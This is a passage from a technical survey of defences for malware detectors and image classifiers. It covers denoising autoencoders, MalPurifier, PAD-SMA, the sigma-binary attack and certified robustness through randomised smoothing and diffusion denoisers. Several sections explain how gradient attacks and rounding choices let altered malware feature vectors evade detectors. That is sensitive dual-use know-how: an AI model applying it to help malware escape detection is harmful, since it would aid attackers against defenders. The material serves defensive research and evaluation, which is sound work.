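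### The AICS 2019 challenge

Researchers who design both the defence and the attacks may tune one to the other. MIT Lincoln Laboratory avoided this in a malware challenge for the 2019 workshop on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security (AICS). Entrants had to sort Windows malware into five types, such as worms, trojans and adware. They received 12,536 labelled training examples, none of them adversarial, and 3,133 unlabelled test examples, some of which the organisers had altered by undisclosed methods. Each example had 106,428 features based on API calls and sequences of up to three calls. The organisers had replaced the call names with numbers, so entrants couldn't tell which changes would leave a program working.

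Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples*, describe the entry that won. They built it on six principles:

1. Learn as much as possible about the attack. The first test set contained negative values that would have given away adversarial examples, but the organisers replaced it.
2. Prepare for a white-box attacker, since one who knows less can do no more harm with the same budget.
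3. Combine several classifiers. The entry averaged ten, each trained on a random half of the features.
4. Reduce every feature to 0 or 1 (binarisation), so that an attacker gains nothing by making small changes to its value.
5. Train on adversarial examples. The team didn't know which features the attacker could change, so they used small changes to any of them and called this adversarial regularisation.
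6. Use a denoising autoencoder to learn features that reflect what the malware does and ignore the attacker's additions.

For the last of these, training minimised

‖ae(M(x)) − x‖² + ‖ae(x′) − x‖²

where ae is the autoencoder, M(x) is the input with salt-and-pepper noise and x′ is an adversarial example. The classifier then used the encoder's internal representation, so here too it never received a denoised input. To explain why this should work, the team cite a proof that an ideal denoiser's output is a weighted average of nearby clean inputs. That proof assumes Gaussian noise, so it doesn't directly cover flipped bits.

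The organisers scored entries by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each malware type, then averages over types so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The winning entry scored 88.30% on unaltered examples and 63.0% on adversarial ones. Its final score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 73.60%, the highest of any team.

### How much the autoencoder contributed

The autoencoder was in six of the ten classifiers according to the 2018 paper, and in four according to the 2020 version. After the organisers released the correct labels, Li, Li and colleagues tested parts of their system separately, but none of the classifiers in the table of these results used an autoencoder.

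| System | Macro F1, unaltered | Macro F1, adversarial | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 88.91% | 35.00% | 50.23% |
| Binarisation | 87.99% | 35.47% | 50.56% |
| Adversarial regularisation | 87.98% | 58.93% | 70.58% |
| Both | 87.87% | 59.87% | 71.22% |
| Five classifiers with both | 88.58% | 62.95% | 73.60% |

A combination of five classifiers without an autoencoder exactly matched the winning score. Nearly all of the gain came from adversarial regularisation, and combining classifiers added most of the rest. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the team now had the test labels and could see which settings worked best. The autoencoder may have helped the original entry a little, but this experiment provides no evidence that it did. The 2020 abstract also attributes the win to an accuracy of 76.02%, but that figure belongs to the later five-classifier system.

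The results were more favourable to the autoencoder in a separate experiment by Li, Li and colleagues. They used Drebin, a standard collection of Android apps, and ran white-box attacks on each system with 800 malicious apps. The table shows the share that each system still detected. The Grosse attack adds the features that most influence the classifier's output, and BCA adds the most damaging feature at each step. The PGD attacks can add or remove features.

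| Attack | Plain network | Autoencoder | Adversarial training | Both | Five classifiers with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | 11.63% | 40.88% | 68.25% | 69.13% | 79.75% |
| Grosse | 0.00% | 35.50% | 60.75% | 81.13% | 91.75% |
| BCA | 0.00% | 35.38% | 61.13% | 81.50% | 91.75% |
| PGD, one feature per step | 0.00% | 51.00% | 69.50% | 81.25% | 88.50% |
| PGD, all features per step | 0.00% | 35.38% | 90.38% | 85.50% | 73.63% |

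On its own, the autoencoder let at least one attack through about 65% of the time. Adding it to adversarial training improved detection by 12 to 20 percentage points against the three attacks that change one or a few features at a time, but lowered detection by about five points against the last attack in the table. Adversarial training also raised the false alarm rate from 0.32% of harmless apps with the plain network to 1.78%. Adding the autoencoder left the rate at 1.69%, and using five classifiers raised it to 2.46%.

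The PGD scores may be too high, because those attacks search over fractional values and then move to the nearest allowed vector of 0s and 1s, which can undo part of the attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025) discusses the difficulty of testing defences on binary data and introduces sigma-binary, an attack designed for such data.

### Restoring Windows programs

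More recent work again puts a repair network in front of the classifier. *ProDef-MDS* (Nguyễn, Lê and colleagues, 2025) defends Windows malware detectors with a "restoration module" that combines a U-Net with a spatial transformer, a component that can shift or rescale its input. The module was trained on adversarial examples from five gradient-based attacks (FGSM, two lengths of PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool) and from a generative network. Several classifiers can share one module, so they do not each need retraining.

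A defence module raised one classifier's F1 score under the DeepFool attack from 1.6% to 96.6% in a test on nearly 10,000 Windows files, according to the researchers' university, UIT (2025). Retraining the classifier on adversarial examples instead gave 93.0%. With the module, the classifier scored about 95% on clean files.

The score is slightly higher under attack than without one, even though DeepFool has no distance limit. This suggests that the attacks targeted only the classifier, not the module. The module was also trained on the same kinds of attack, which made the test even easier, as it did for the digit denoisers of Sahay and colleagues.

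### Random noise in malware images

Some detectors treat a program's bytes as the pixels of an image. Dong and Kotenko (2025), in *Enhancing Malware Detection Resilience*, trained a U-Net to remove random noise from such images. They describe the U-Net as part of a generative adversarial network, but the only loss they give for it is the squared error between its output and the clean image. A U-Net trained with that loss alone is a denoising autoencoder.

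On a collection with 25 families of malware, the classifier scored 98.48% with clean training pictures. Under Gaussian noise, denoising raised its accuracy from 23.73% to 79.31%. Under speckle noise, which is proportional to each pixel's brightness, denoising raised it from 84.51% to 88.84%. The paper's abstract combines the two results when it reports a rise from 23.73% to 88.84% under Gaussian noise.

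Dong and Kotenko present the noise as a stand-in for the tricks malware authors use to disguise their code. But they added it to the training images and tested the classifiers on clean ones, whereas an attacker trying to evade a detector alters a new program after the detector is trained. The low scores therefore reflect training data that was much noisier than the test data. One classifier trained on images with Gaussian noise classified only 1.08% of the test images correctly, worse than the 4% expected from guessing among 25 families. Denoising the training images removed much of the mismatch between training and test data.

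Even if the test pictures contained the noise, the experiment would reveal little about attackers, because nobody chose the noise to fool the classifier. Adding Gaussian noise to every pixel would also change nearly every byte of the program, so it would almost certainly no longer run.

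## MalPurifier and the strength of white-box tests on malware detectors

MalPurifier, an Android defence by Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, puts a denoising autoencoder in front of a malware detector and leaves the detector unchanged. They report that it catches more than nine in ten malicious apps even when the attacker has full knowledge of both networks. This is the strongest claim made for any malware defence with this design. They first described the system in 2023, and in 2026 they added a comparison with other purifiers and a test on a different kind of feature.

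### How MalPurifier learns to clean an app

The detector is a small network that reads 10,000 binary features. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues train it on clean apps and then freeze it. The purifier has two layers of 600 units in its encoder and two in its decoder. It learns from pairs of altered and original feature vectors, and the kind of alteration depends on whether the app is malicious.

Malicious apps receive adversarial changes of rising strength. The first batch stays as it is, and each later batch gets slightly stronger changes, so the purifier sees everything from untouched malware to heavily altered malware. For an app x, the attack starts from a random alteration and follows gradients to find an x′ that makes this distance large:

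Δ(x, x′) = ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖²

F is the output of one of the detector's hidden layers, so the attack tries to modify the app in a way that changes this output, without aiming directly for a "benign" classification. A final step turns the attack's result back into 0s and 1s.

For harmless apps, the designers use random flips in training only, rather than adversarial changes, because attackers have little reason to disguise a harmless app as malware. Each feature flips with a probability of 0.001, or about ten flips per app. Without these flips, a purifier trained to restore malware might also make harmless apps look suspicious, which the designers call over-purification.

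The loss adds two errors with equal weight:

L = ½ · ‖x − g(x′)‖² + ½ · ‖F(x) − F(g(x′))‖²

The first term is ordinary denoising. The second penalises differences between the detector's hidden-layer responses to the purified app and to the original, much as Liao and colleagues did with their guided denoiser for photographs. Accuracy with that denoiser fell to 0% under an end-to-end attack, and MalPurifier shares one of its weaknesses. It is trained only on adversarial examples from attacks on the detector alone, so the training data includes no changes designed to exploit the purifier.

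### The cost on ordinary apps

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues used two collections of Android apps. Drebin's malware dates from before 2013, and their selection from Androzoo dates from 2021. The table also includes PAD-SMA, a rival defence that Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) introduced in *PAD*.

| Dataset | System | Accuracy | False positives | Missed malware | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
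| Drebin | Detector alone | 98.72% | 0.51% | 8.07% | 93.58% | 592 s |
| Drebin | MalPurifier | 97.00% | 2.55% | 7.05% | 86.23% | 750 s |
| Drebin | PAD-SMA | 97.87% | 1.70% | 5.94% | 89.93% | 21,627 s |
| Androzoo | Detector alone | 99.23% | 0.32% | 1.22% | 99.23% | 527 s |
| Androzoo | MalPurifier | 98.57% | 2.30% | 0.59% | 98.59% | 696 s |
| Androzoo | PAD-SMA | 98.73% | 0.90% | 1.62% | 98.77% | 29,837 s |

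On Drebin, accuracy falls by less than two percentage points, but false positives rise fivefold. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,078 malicious apps and roughly 9,550 harmless ones. In such a set, the purifier would catch about 11 more malicious apps and raise about 195 more false alarms, so F1 falls much further than accuracy. F1 hardly changes on Androzoo because half of that test set is malware. The mix of apps in an ordinary app store would be closer to Drebin's.

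MalPurifier's main practical advantage over PAD-SMA is speed. It trains in under 13 minutes, while PAD-SMA takes six to eight hours.

### The reported robustness

According to the 2026 abstract, MalPurifier achieves robust accuracy of at least 90.91% across 37 attacks. Eight of these use an obfuscation tool, which disguises an app's code without using the detector. Twelve are made without knowledge of the defence, and 17 are white-box. Without MalPurifier, the detector failed almost completely against the obfuscation attacks. With it, detection was 100% on Drebin and at least 95% against seven of the eight on Androzoo. The lowest accuracy under white-box attack was 90.91% on Drebin and 97.44% on Androzoo.

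Zhou, Cheng and colleagues also replaced their autoencoder with four other purifiers: a variational autoencoder, a generative adversarial network, a diffusion model and principal component analysis. All did well on clean apps, where two narrowly beat the denoising autoencoder on one dataset each. Under five attacks described as white-box, the denoising autoencoder kept at least 95.08% accuracy on Drebin and 99.24% on Androzoo, while several of the others dropped as low as 0%.

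This comparison is less informative than it looks, because it isn't clear whether the rivals were trained on the same altered malware. If they weren't, the result may reflect the training data more than the type of network. The comparison may also have used defence-blind attacks, since its minimum score of 99.24% is exactly the lowest score in the defence-blind table for Androzoo. In the main white-box test on Androzoo, MalPurifier had a lower score, 97.44%, against a mixture of PGD attacks that is one of the five attacks in the comparison.

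The purifier also worked in front of four other types of detector without retraining. Each detector's smallest improvement across the attacks ranged from about 8 percentage points for a recurrent network to nearly 88 for a deeper fully connected one.

In a further test, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues replaced the binary features with features from the call graph, a map of which parts of a program call which others. The new features record how often one software package calls another, compressed to ten numbers. The researchers retrained every defence on these features and added 500 obfuscated apps to the purifier's training data. Four attacks could query the detector up to ten times, and a fifth had white-box access and could make up to 50 changes.

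MalPurifier detected between 78.71% and 94.38% of the attacked apps, compared with 47.07% to 75.37% for PAD-SMA and at most 16.42% for the undefended detector. The attacks altered real apps instead of feature vectors, and an app that crashed or failed to build counted as a failed attack. This rule is sensible because broken malware does no harm, but it can make a defence look better when the attack software is unreliable. The most damaging attack on MalPurifier chose its changes at random. On Drebin, it reduced detection to 79.74%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 92.08%. When a white-box attack does less damage than random changes, it is a warning sign that the attack is weak.

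### An analysis of the white-box figures

The next table gives the detection rates for malicious apps with binary features. MaxMA runs three PGD attacks and keeps the most damaging result, while the stepwise version switches among kinds of PGD step as it runs. The pointwise attack flips features at random, then undoes as many flips as it can. Orthogonal attacks try to evade two networks at once without letting progress against one undo progress against the other.

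| White-box attack | Detector alone, Drebin | PAD-SMA, Drebin | MalPurifier, Drebin | MalPurifier, Androzoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.93% | 94.06% | 95.08% | 99.41% |
| BCA | 0.00% | 80.15% | 90.91% | 99.37% |
| Grosse | 0.00% | 78.76% | 90.91% | 99.37% |
| PGD, L1 | 0.00% | 77.83% | 99.72% | 99.41% |
| PGD, L2 | 9.83% | 92.30% | 95.08% | 97.75% |
| PGD, L∞ | 0.00% | 94.25% | 95.08% | 99.41% |
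| Iterative FGSM with random rounding | 0.00% | 94.25% | 95.08% | 99.41% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.00% | 95.55% | 100.00% | 99.41% |
| Pointwise | 0.00% | 87.65% | 99.72% | 99.37% |
| MaxMA | 0.00% | 77.37% | 95.08% | 97.44% |
| MaxMA, repeated | 0.00% | 77.83% | 95.08% | 97.44% |
| Stepwise mixture | 0.00% | 88.22% | 95.08% | 99.41% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 93.69% | 96.94% | 99.41% |
| Five orthogonal attacks (each) | – | 94.25% | 95.08% | 99.41% |

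On Drebin, 11 of the 17 attacks left MalPurifier's detection rate unchanged at 95.08%, or 1,025 of the 1,078 malicious apps. Four attacks raised the rate, and only BCA and Grosse lowered it. On Androzoo, 11 attacks again left the rate unchanged.

No independent attack on MalPurifier appears to have been published, so any judgement of these figures has to be inferred from the designers' own tables. Most of the attacks probably made little progress. On Drebin, 53 malicious apps get past the system without any changes. PGD with the L1 norm got only three past it, fewer than with no attack at all, while BCA got 98 past. Both attacks change one feature at a time, and PGD had 500 steps to BCA's 100, so a well-run PGD attack should have got at least as many past as BCA did.

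Other details suggest that some of the attacks weren't properly adapted to the purifier:

- AutoAttack's scores are identical in the defence-blind and white-box tables, to the last digit, for all five defences that appear in both and on both datasets. Knowing about the defence apparently changed nothing, for MalPurifier or for any of its rivals.
- The orthogonal attacks come from work on systems that reject suspicious inputs, where the attacker has to fool a classifier and stay below a detector's threshold. MalPurifier rejects nothing. Its attacker has only one condition to meet, that f(g(x)) gives the wrong answer.
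- In a plot of the apps altered by the L2 attack, many drift towards the harmless ones before purification and return to the malicious ones afterwards. A successful end-to-end attack would do the reverse, since only the purified version reaches the detector.

The designers also ran a mimicry attack, which needs no gradients, but left it out of the 37. MalPurifier's detection rate fell to 60% or less, and fell further when the attacker had more harmless apps to imitate. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues explain that the purifier treats the disguised malware as a harmless app and restores it as one. If the white-box attacker may make the same changes, the true white-box detection rate can't be above 60% either, and the gradient attacks failed to find these examples.

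This does not prove that the defence is weak against small changes. A purifier that undid every attack would produce the same table, because the detector would still catch the same 1,025 apps and miss the same 53. The designers' feature-by-feature analysis gives some support to this possibility. On Drebin, the iterative FGSM attack and a MaxMA attack that did not account for the defence changed up to 85% of the features in some categories, and the purifier reversed most of the changes. But a purifier trained on heavily altered malware should easily recognise changes that large.

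Broken attacks also can't explain the result, since most of them reduced the bare detector to 0% and several did real damage to PAD-SMA. On Drebin, random flips and the pointwise attack beat the bare detector every time but almost never beat MalPurifier. Neither attack uses gradients, so gradient masking can't explain their failure. This is some evidence of real robustness, although random flips are the kind of noise a denoiser handles best.

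The rates above 95.08% may also have a harmless explanation. In training, every app with adversarial changes was malicious, so the purifier may have learned to treat signs of tampering as signs of malware. An attack that leaves such signs would then cause the system to detect some apps it would otherwise miss.

MalPurifier's baseline detection rate on Drebin is uncertain. Its miss rate of 7.05% on clean apps implies a detection rate of 92.95%, but the attack tables give 95.08% without an attack. The corresponding figures for Androzoo agree. If 92.95% is right for Drebin, 15 of the 17 attacks made malware easier to detect.

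Zhou, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a fully informed attacker might bypass MalPurifier by making the autoencoder produce a misleading output. An end-to-end attack searches for inputs that cause this. Until someone runs a strong attack of this kind, the 90.91% and 97.44% figures are best read as upper bounds.

### PAD-SMA and its guarantee

Figures like these can change when someone else tests the defence, as they did for PAD-SMA. PAD-SMA adds a second network rather than a denoiser. This network scores how far an app lies from ordinary data, and the system rejects a "benign" classification when the score is too high. Li, Cui and colleagues trained both networks on adversarial examples from the stepwise mixture of attacks.

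They gave the second network a convex, bowl-like shape to make the attacker's problem easier to analyse. An attacker wants a high classification loss and a low score from the second network, ψ, so the attacker tries to maximise

J(x′) = L(f(x′), malicious) − λ·ψ(x′)

If the bowl is steep enough, J has a single peak, and gradient steps move towards it instead of getting stuck on a lower one. Adversarial training can then use something close to the worst attack. Li, Cui and colleagues prove that after T steps

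(J* − J_T) / (J* − J₀) ≤ exp( −(T/d) · r )

where J₀ is the starting value, J* is the peak, d is the number of features and r is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the curvature of the two networks.

The bound is very loose at the sizes they used. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, the right-hand side is at least e^(−0.01), or about 0.99, so the theorem guarantees at most that the attack covers about 1% of the distance to the peak. The theorem also addresses how well the search works, not how many attacks the trained detector will withstand. Their own measurements on Malscan, another collection of Android apps, showed that J was not always single-peaked.

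The experimental results still looked strong. On Malscan, accuracy stayed at or above 83.45% under every adaptive attack except mimicry guided by several harmless apps, which cut it to as little as 53.68%. Clean accuracy fell from 97.70% to 95.54%. The results also had the flat pattern seen with MalPurifier. The detection rate was exactly 99.65% both without an attack and under six of the 18 adaptive attacks, including all five orthogonal ones.

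### How careless rounding weakens an attack

Gradient attacks on binary features must round fractional values to 0 or 1. The usual method uses a threshold of 0.5, while another rounds each value up with a probability equal to the value, so 0.7 has a 70% chance of becoming 1.

For example, suppose a detector flags an app when its score is above zero, the app scores 1.2, and the attacker can raise any of three features from 0 to 1, each lowering the score by up to 1. The smallest change by straight-line distance raises all three features to 0.4, which brings the score to zero. Rounding at 0.5 sets all three back to 0, so the app is unchanged and the detector still flags it. The result counts as a successful defence, even though changing any two features from 0 to 1 would have lowered the score to −0.8 and evaded detection. Random rounding would change at least two features only about 35% of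 the time.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025), Jafari and Shameli-Sendi measured this effect on Malscan. They kept the attacks the same but replaced the rounding with a method that prioritises the most important changes. The table shows the share of malicious apps that evaded detection. The sigma-zero attack is designed to change as few features as possible. The second and third defences use adversarial training with iterative FGSM and MaxMA, respectively.

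| Defence | Carlini-Wagner, best older rounding | Carlini-Wagner, new rounding | Sigma-zero, best older rounding | Sigma-zero, new rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.45% | 100.00% | 94.88% | 100.00% |
| Adversarial training, FGSM | 26.10% | 68.36% | 78.64% | 85.95% |
| Adversarial training, MaxMA | 37.18% | 65.37% | 81.31% | 92.56% |
| PAD-SMA | 8.25% | 36.82% | 69.91% | 79.64% |

With the older rounding, a detector with no defence seemed to withstand half of the Carlini-Wagner attacks. For PAD-SMA, better rounding alone raised the attack's success rate from 8.25% to 36.82%. Rounding weakens the Carlini-Wagner attack most because the attack makes small changes to many features, as in the example. Sigma-zero concentrates its changes, so rounding weakens it less.

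Rounding could also explain some of MalPurifier's flat results. If rounding removes all of an attack's changes, the result is the original app, and the detection rate stays the same. The white-box L∞ attack on MalPurifier took 500 steps of 0.002, so a feature that starts at 0 needs at least 250 upward steps to reach 0.5. If the gradient keeps changing direction, few features will reach 0.5. Rounding can't explain the iterative FGSM result, because that attack did change many features.

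### The sigma-binary attack

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi then built an attack for binary data from the start. Sigma-binary replaces the count of changed features, which has no useful gradient, with a smooth approximation:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

Here δᵢ is the change to feature i and σ is a small constant. Each term is 0 for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for a fully changed one, so the sum is close to the number of changed features. The attack minimises this sum together with the losses for the detector and any second network, and uses the new rounding throughout. It runs for up to 10,000 steps, whereas Li, Cui and colleagues used at most 500 for their PGD attacks.

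| Defence | Success, up to 10 features changed | Success, up to 50 | Success, no limit | Median number changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 4 |
| Adversarial training, FGSM | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 10 |
| Adversarial training, MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 13 |

PAD-SMA kept at least 83.45% accuracy under the gradient attacks its designers ran, but sigma-binary got 94.56% of malicious apps past it. Adversarial training still helped, because the attacker had to change more features than with the undefended detector. But PAD-SMA, the most elaborate of these defences, was easier to evade with ten or fifty changes than plain adversarial training with MaxMA.

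The new attack accounted for only part of the difference. PGD with the L2 norm succeeded against PAD-SMA 4.10% of the time in the designers' tests, but 79.90% of the time in tests by Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, who used more steps, settings tuned to each defence and better rounding. Knowledge of the defence mattered even more. When they ran sigma-binary against PAD-SMA's malware detector and ignored the second network, only 3.32% of the altered apps got past the defence.

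Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did not test MalPurifier, but their results are indirectly relevant to it because its designers borrowed many of the attacks and settings that had failed to reveal PAD-SMA's weaknesses. The two defences work differently, so an attack's success rate against one can't be assumed for the other. MalPurifier might resist a tuned attack better than PAD-SMA does, or it might do worse because its designers never adversarially trained the detector behind the purifier.

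Sigma-binary also changes only lists of features, so its success rates don't measure how many working malicious apps would escape detection. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) found that many earlier methods for applying such attacks to real apps produce programs that fail to build or no longer behave as intended.

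## Denoising random noise: proofs of robustness and diffusion models

Randomised smoothing comes with a proof that no change to the input below a certain length can alter the system's answer, so a better attack can't overturn the result, as one did for PAD-SMA. The method works well only if the classifier stays accurate under heavy Gaussian noise, which many denoising autoencoders learn to remove.

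### Voting over noisy copies

A smoothed classifier makes many copies of an input and adds fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every value in each copy. It then classifies all the copies and returns the most common answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the input without changing that answer. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy. With two classes, the answer stays the same under every change whose L2 length is less than

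R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This distance is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left, so it is 0 when p is 0.5 and grows as p approaches 1. With more than two classes, the formula still gives a valid radius if we treat all the other classes as one.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier gives the same answer on 90% of noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.32. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, and a change of length 0.32 spread evenly over them alters each by about 1.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. For comparison, the attack that broke MagNet on images of this size needed changes with an average length of 0.45.

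The proof looks for the worst possible classifier. An attacker's change δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the length of δ. Among all classifiers that give the top answer on a share p of the original cloud, Cohen and colleagues found the one that gives it least often on the shifted cloud. It divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and after the shift its share for the top answer is

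Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

In the example, a change of length 0.2 lowers this share from 90% to about 68%, and a change of 0.32 lowers it to 50%, where the majority disappears. Every other classifier with the same p keeps at least as large a share. No larger bound can be proved from p alone, because for any longer change, some classifier with the same p would give a different answer.

For a neural network, nobody can calculate p exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top answer and another 100,000 to estimate a lower bound on p. This method has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, it can't certify a radius larger than about 3.8σ, or 0.95 when σ is 0.25.

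More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. Their ImageNet classifiers were 67% accurate on unattacked photographs with σ at 0.25 and 44% accurate with σ at 1. These classifiers were trained on noisy photographs, because a classifier trained only on clean ones usually mislabels noisy copies, which leaves no correct prediction to certify.

### Removing the noise before classification

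Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, kept the ordinary classifier and put a denoiser D between the noise and the classifier. The system takes its vote over

f( D(x + n) ), with fresh Gaussian noise n for each copy

They compared two ways of training the denoiser. The first uses the ordinary squared error. The second, which they call the stability loss, compares the classifier's answer on the denoised copy with its answer on the clean image:

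cross-entropy( F(D(x + n)), f(x) )

F gives the classifier's probability for each class, and f(x) is the class it chooses. The classifier's weights stay fixed, as they did for the guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues. Denoisers trained with the stability loss left strange artefacts in the images but gave better certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

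Training with the stability loss requires gradients through the classifier, which the defender can't compute without its weights. For cases where the weights are hidden, as with a commercial service, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers. They call this the "black-box" setting, so the term here refers to the defender's knowledge, not the attacker's.

| Dataset and L2 radius | No denoiser | Denoiser trained with substitutes | Denoiser trained with the actual classifier | Classifier retrained on noisy images |
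|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 7% | 45% | 56% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 3% | 20% | 41% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0% | 13% | 19% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 0% | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 29% |

On CIFAR-10, a denoiser trained with the actual classifier came within four percentage points of retraining the classifier. On ImageNet, the gap was 19 points at a radius of 0.5 and 25 points at 1.0. This may be partly because training with the stability loss from the start took too much computation on ImageNet, so Salman and colleagues used it only to fine-tune a denoiser already trained on squared error.

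The 10% in the substitute column for CIFAR-10 means very little. That system classified only 16% of unattacked images correctly, and one that always gave the same answer would score 10% at any radius, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes.

Salman and colleagues also tested four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without access to their models. Adding a denoiser improved certified accuracy on all four. To save money, the researchers sent only 100 noisy copies of each of 100 photographs. That limits the certified radius to about 0.38 when σ is 0.25 and the chance of error is 0.1%.

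The idea of combining a denoising autoencoder with a certificate is slightly older than denoised smoothing. Salman and colleagues credit the idea to Lecuyer and colleagues, who put denoising autoencoders in front of large networks to avoid training those networks from scratch. Lecuyer and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifier, which denoised smoothing avoids.

### Why knowing the denoiser doesn't defeat the proof

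A white-box attacker broke the guided denoiser by finding directions in which it amplified small changes. A denoiser used for smoothing can have the same flaw, but the flaw lowers p and shrinks the certified radius, so the defender sees it.

The earlier three-input example shows how. Its classifier computed x₁ + 10·x₂ and its flawed denoiser returned (x₁ + 20·x₃, 0, 0), so a change of length 0.05 fooled the combined system on the input (1, 0, 0). Now add Gaussian noise with σ at 0.25 to all three inputs before denoising. The combined score, x₁ + 20·x₃, has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25·√401, or about 5. It is positive on only 58% of copies, which gives

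R = 0.25 · Φ⁻¹(0.58) ≈ 0.05

This is exactly the length of the smallest successful attack. The defender learns that the system is fragile without finding that attack. A better denoiser would return (x₁, 0, 0). The score would then be positive on 99.997% of copies, and the radius would be 1, ten times the distance the bare classifier could withstand.

The formula holds for any function f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier, and allows for the worst function that fits the votes. Knowing every weight therefore doesn't help an attacker inside the radius, provided the system draws its noise after the input arrives. Salman and colleagues describe this as turning adversarial defence into the problem of removing Gaussian noise. The denoiser only has to remove noise that the defender added and could train on, whereas a plain denoiser has to remove whatever perturbation an attacker invents.

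### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. It also guarantees nothing about changes longer than the radius.

Certificates from Gaussian noise cover changes up to a given L2 distance, so they give weak protection against the L∞ budgets used in most image studies. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 values. Changing each by one step on the 0-to-255 scale gives a change of L2 length 1.5, and an L∞ budget of 4 steps allows a length of 6.1. The radii in the table therefore cover only tiny changes if an attacker may alter every pixel, but larger ones if the attacker alters only a few. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 1 allows ten pixels to change by 80 steps each, or a hundred pixels by 25 each.

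Changing one binary feature in malware detection moves the input a distance of 1, which is more than any radius that can be certified with 100,000 noisy copies and σ at 0.25. Other kinds of noise can provide certificates for other measures of distance, such as uniform noise for the L1 norm, but Salman and colleagues point out that the denoiser would then have to be trained on that noise.

Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Giving an answer without certifying it takes fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet answer took 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer on 12% of unattacked photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined on 1%. An attacker can make the system decline often by making a change inside the certified radius that brings the vote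 close to a tie.

### Diffusion models as better denoisers

A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually. Its training closely resembles that of a denoising autoencoder. For a clean image x, training picks a noise level, creates the noisy version

xₜ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

and teaches the network to recover x. The value of α falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level t rises. The network receives t as a second input, so a single network learns to denoise at every level. In practice it usually predicts the noise instead of the image, but either one gives the other by simple arithmetic.

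Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used public diffusion models for denoised smoothing. To match the noise that smoothing requires, they chose the level at which

σ² = (1 − α)/α

and scaled the noisy copy by √α. They then ran the network once and passed its estimate of the clean image to an ordinary classifier, without retraining either network.

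The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. The last column shows the best result at each radius among the earlier methods that Carlini and colleagues list, most of which train a special classifier.

| L2 radius | Denoised smoothing, 2020 | Diffusion denoiser | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.0% | 71.1% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 14.0% | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.5 | 6.0% | 38.1% | 39.8% |
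| 2.0 | – | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | – | 13.1% | 23.4% |

Carlini and colleagues say that their method beats all earlier ones up to a radius of 2, but in their own figures it is slightly behind from 1.5 onwards. The gain over the 2020 system comes partly from a much stronger classifier, which is 88.6% accurate on clean photographs. A test on CIFAR-10 removed that advantage by using a classifier trained only on that dataset. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was still 55.7%, compared with 41% for the 2020 system.

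To find out why diffusion models do better, they trained new ones for CIFAR-10 on restricted ranges of noise. The next table shows the classifier's accuracy on noisy images after a single denoising pass. In the first row, a separate network handles each noise level.

| Noise levels in training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level in the test | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
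| All three test levels | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Every level from 0 to 1 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| Full diffusion range | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

A network trained on several noise levels outperformed a network trained on only one, even at that one level. The networks trained on a single level also did badly at other levels. The one trained at 0.25 gave only 16.2% accuracy at 0.5. Most denoising autoencoders in the defence literature are trained on one level or a narrow range, so training them on several levels may be an easy way to improve them.

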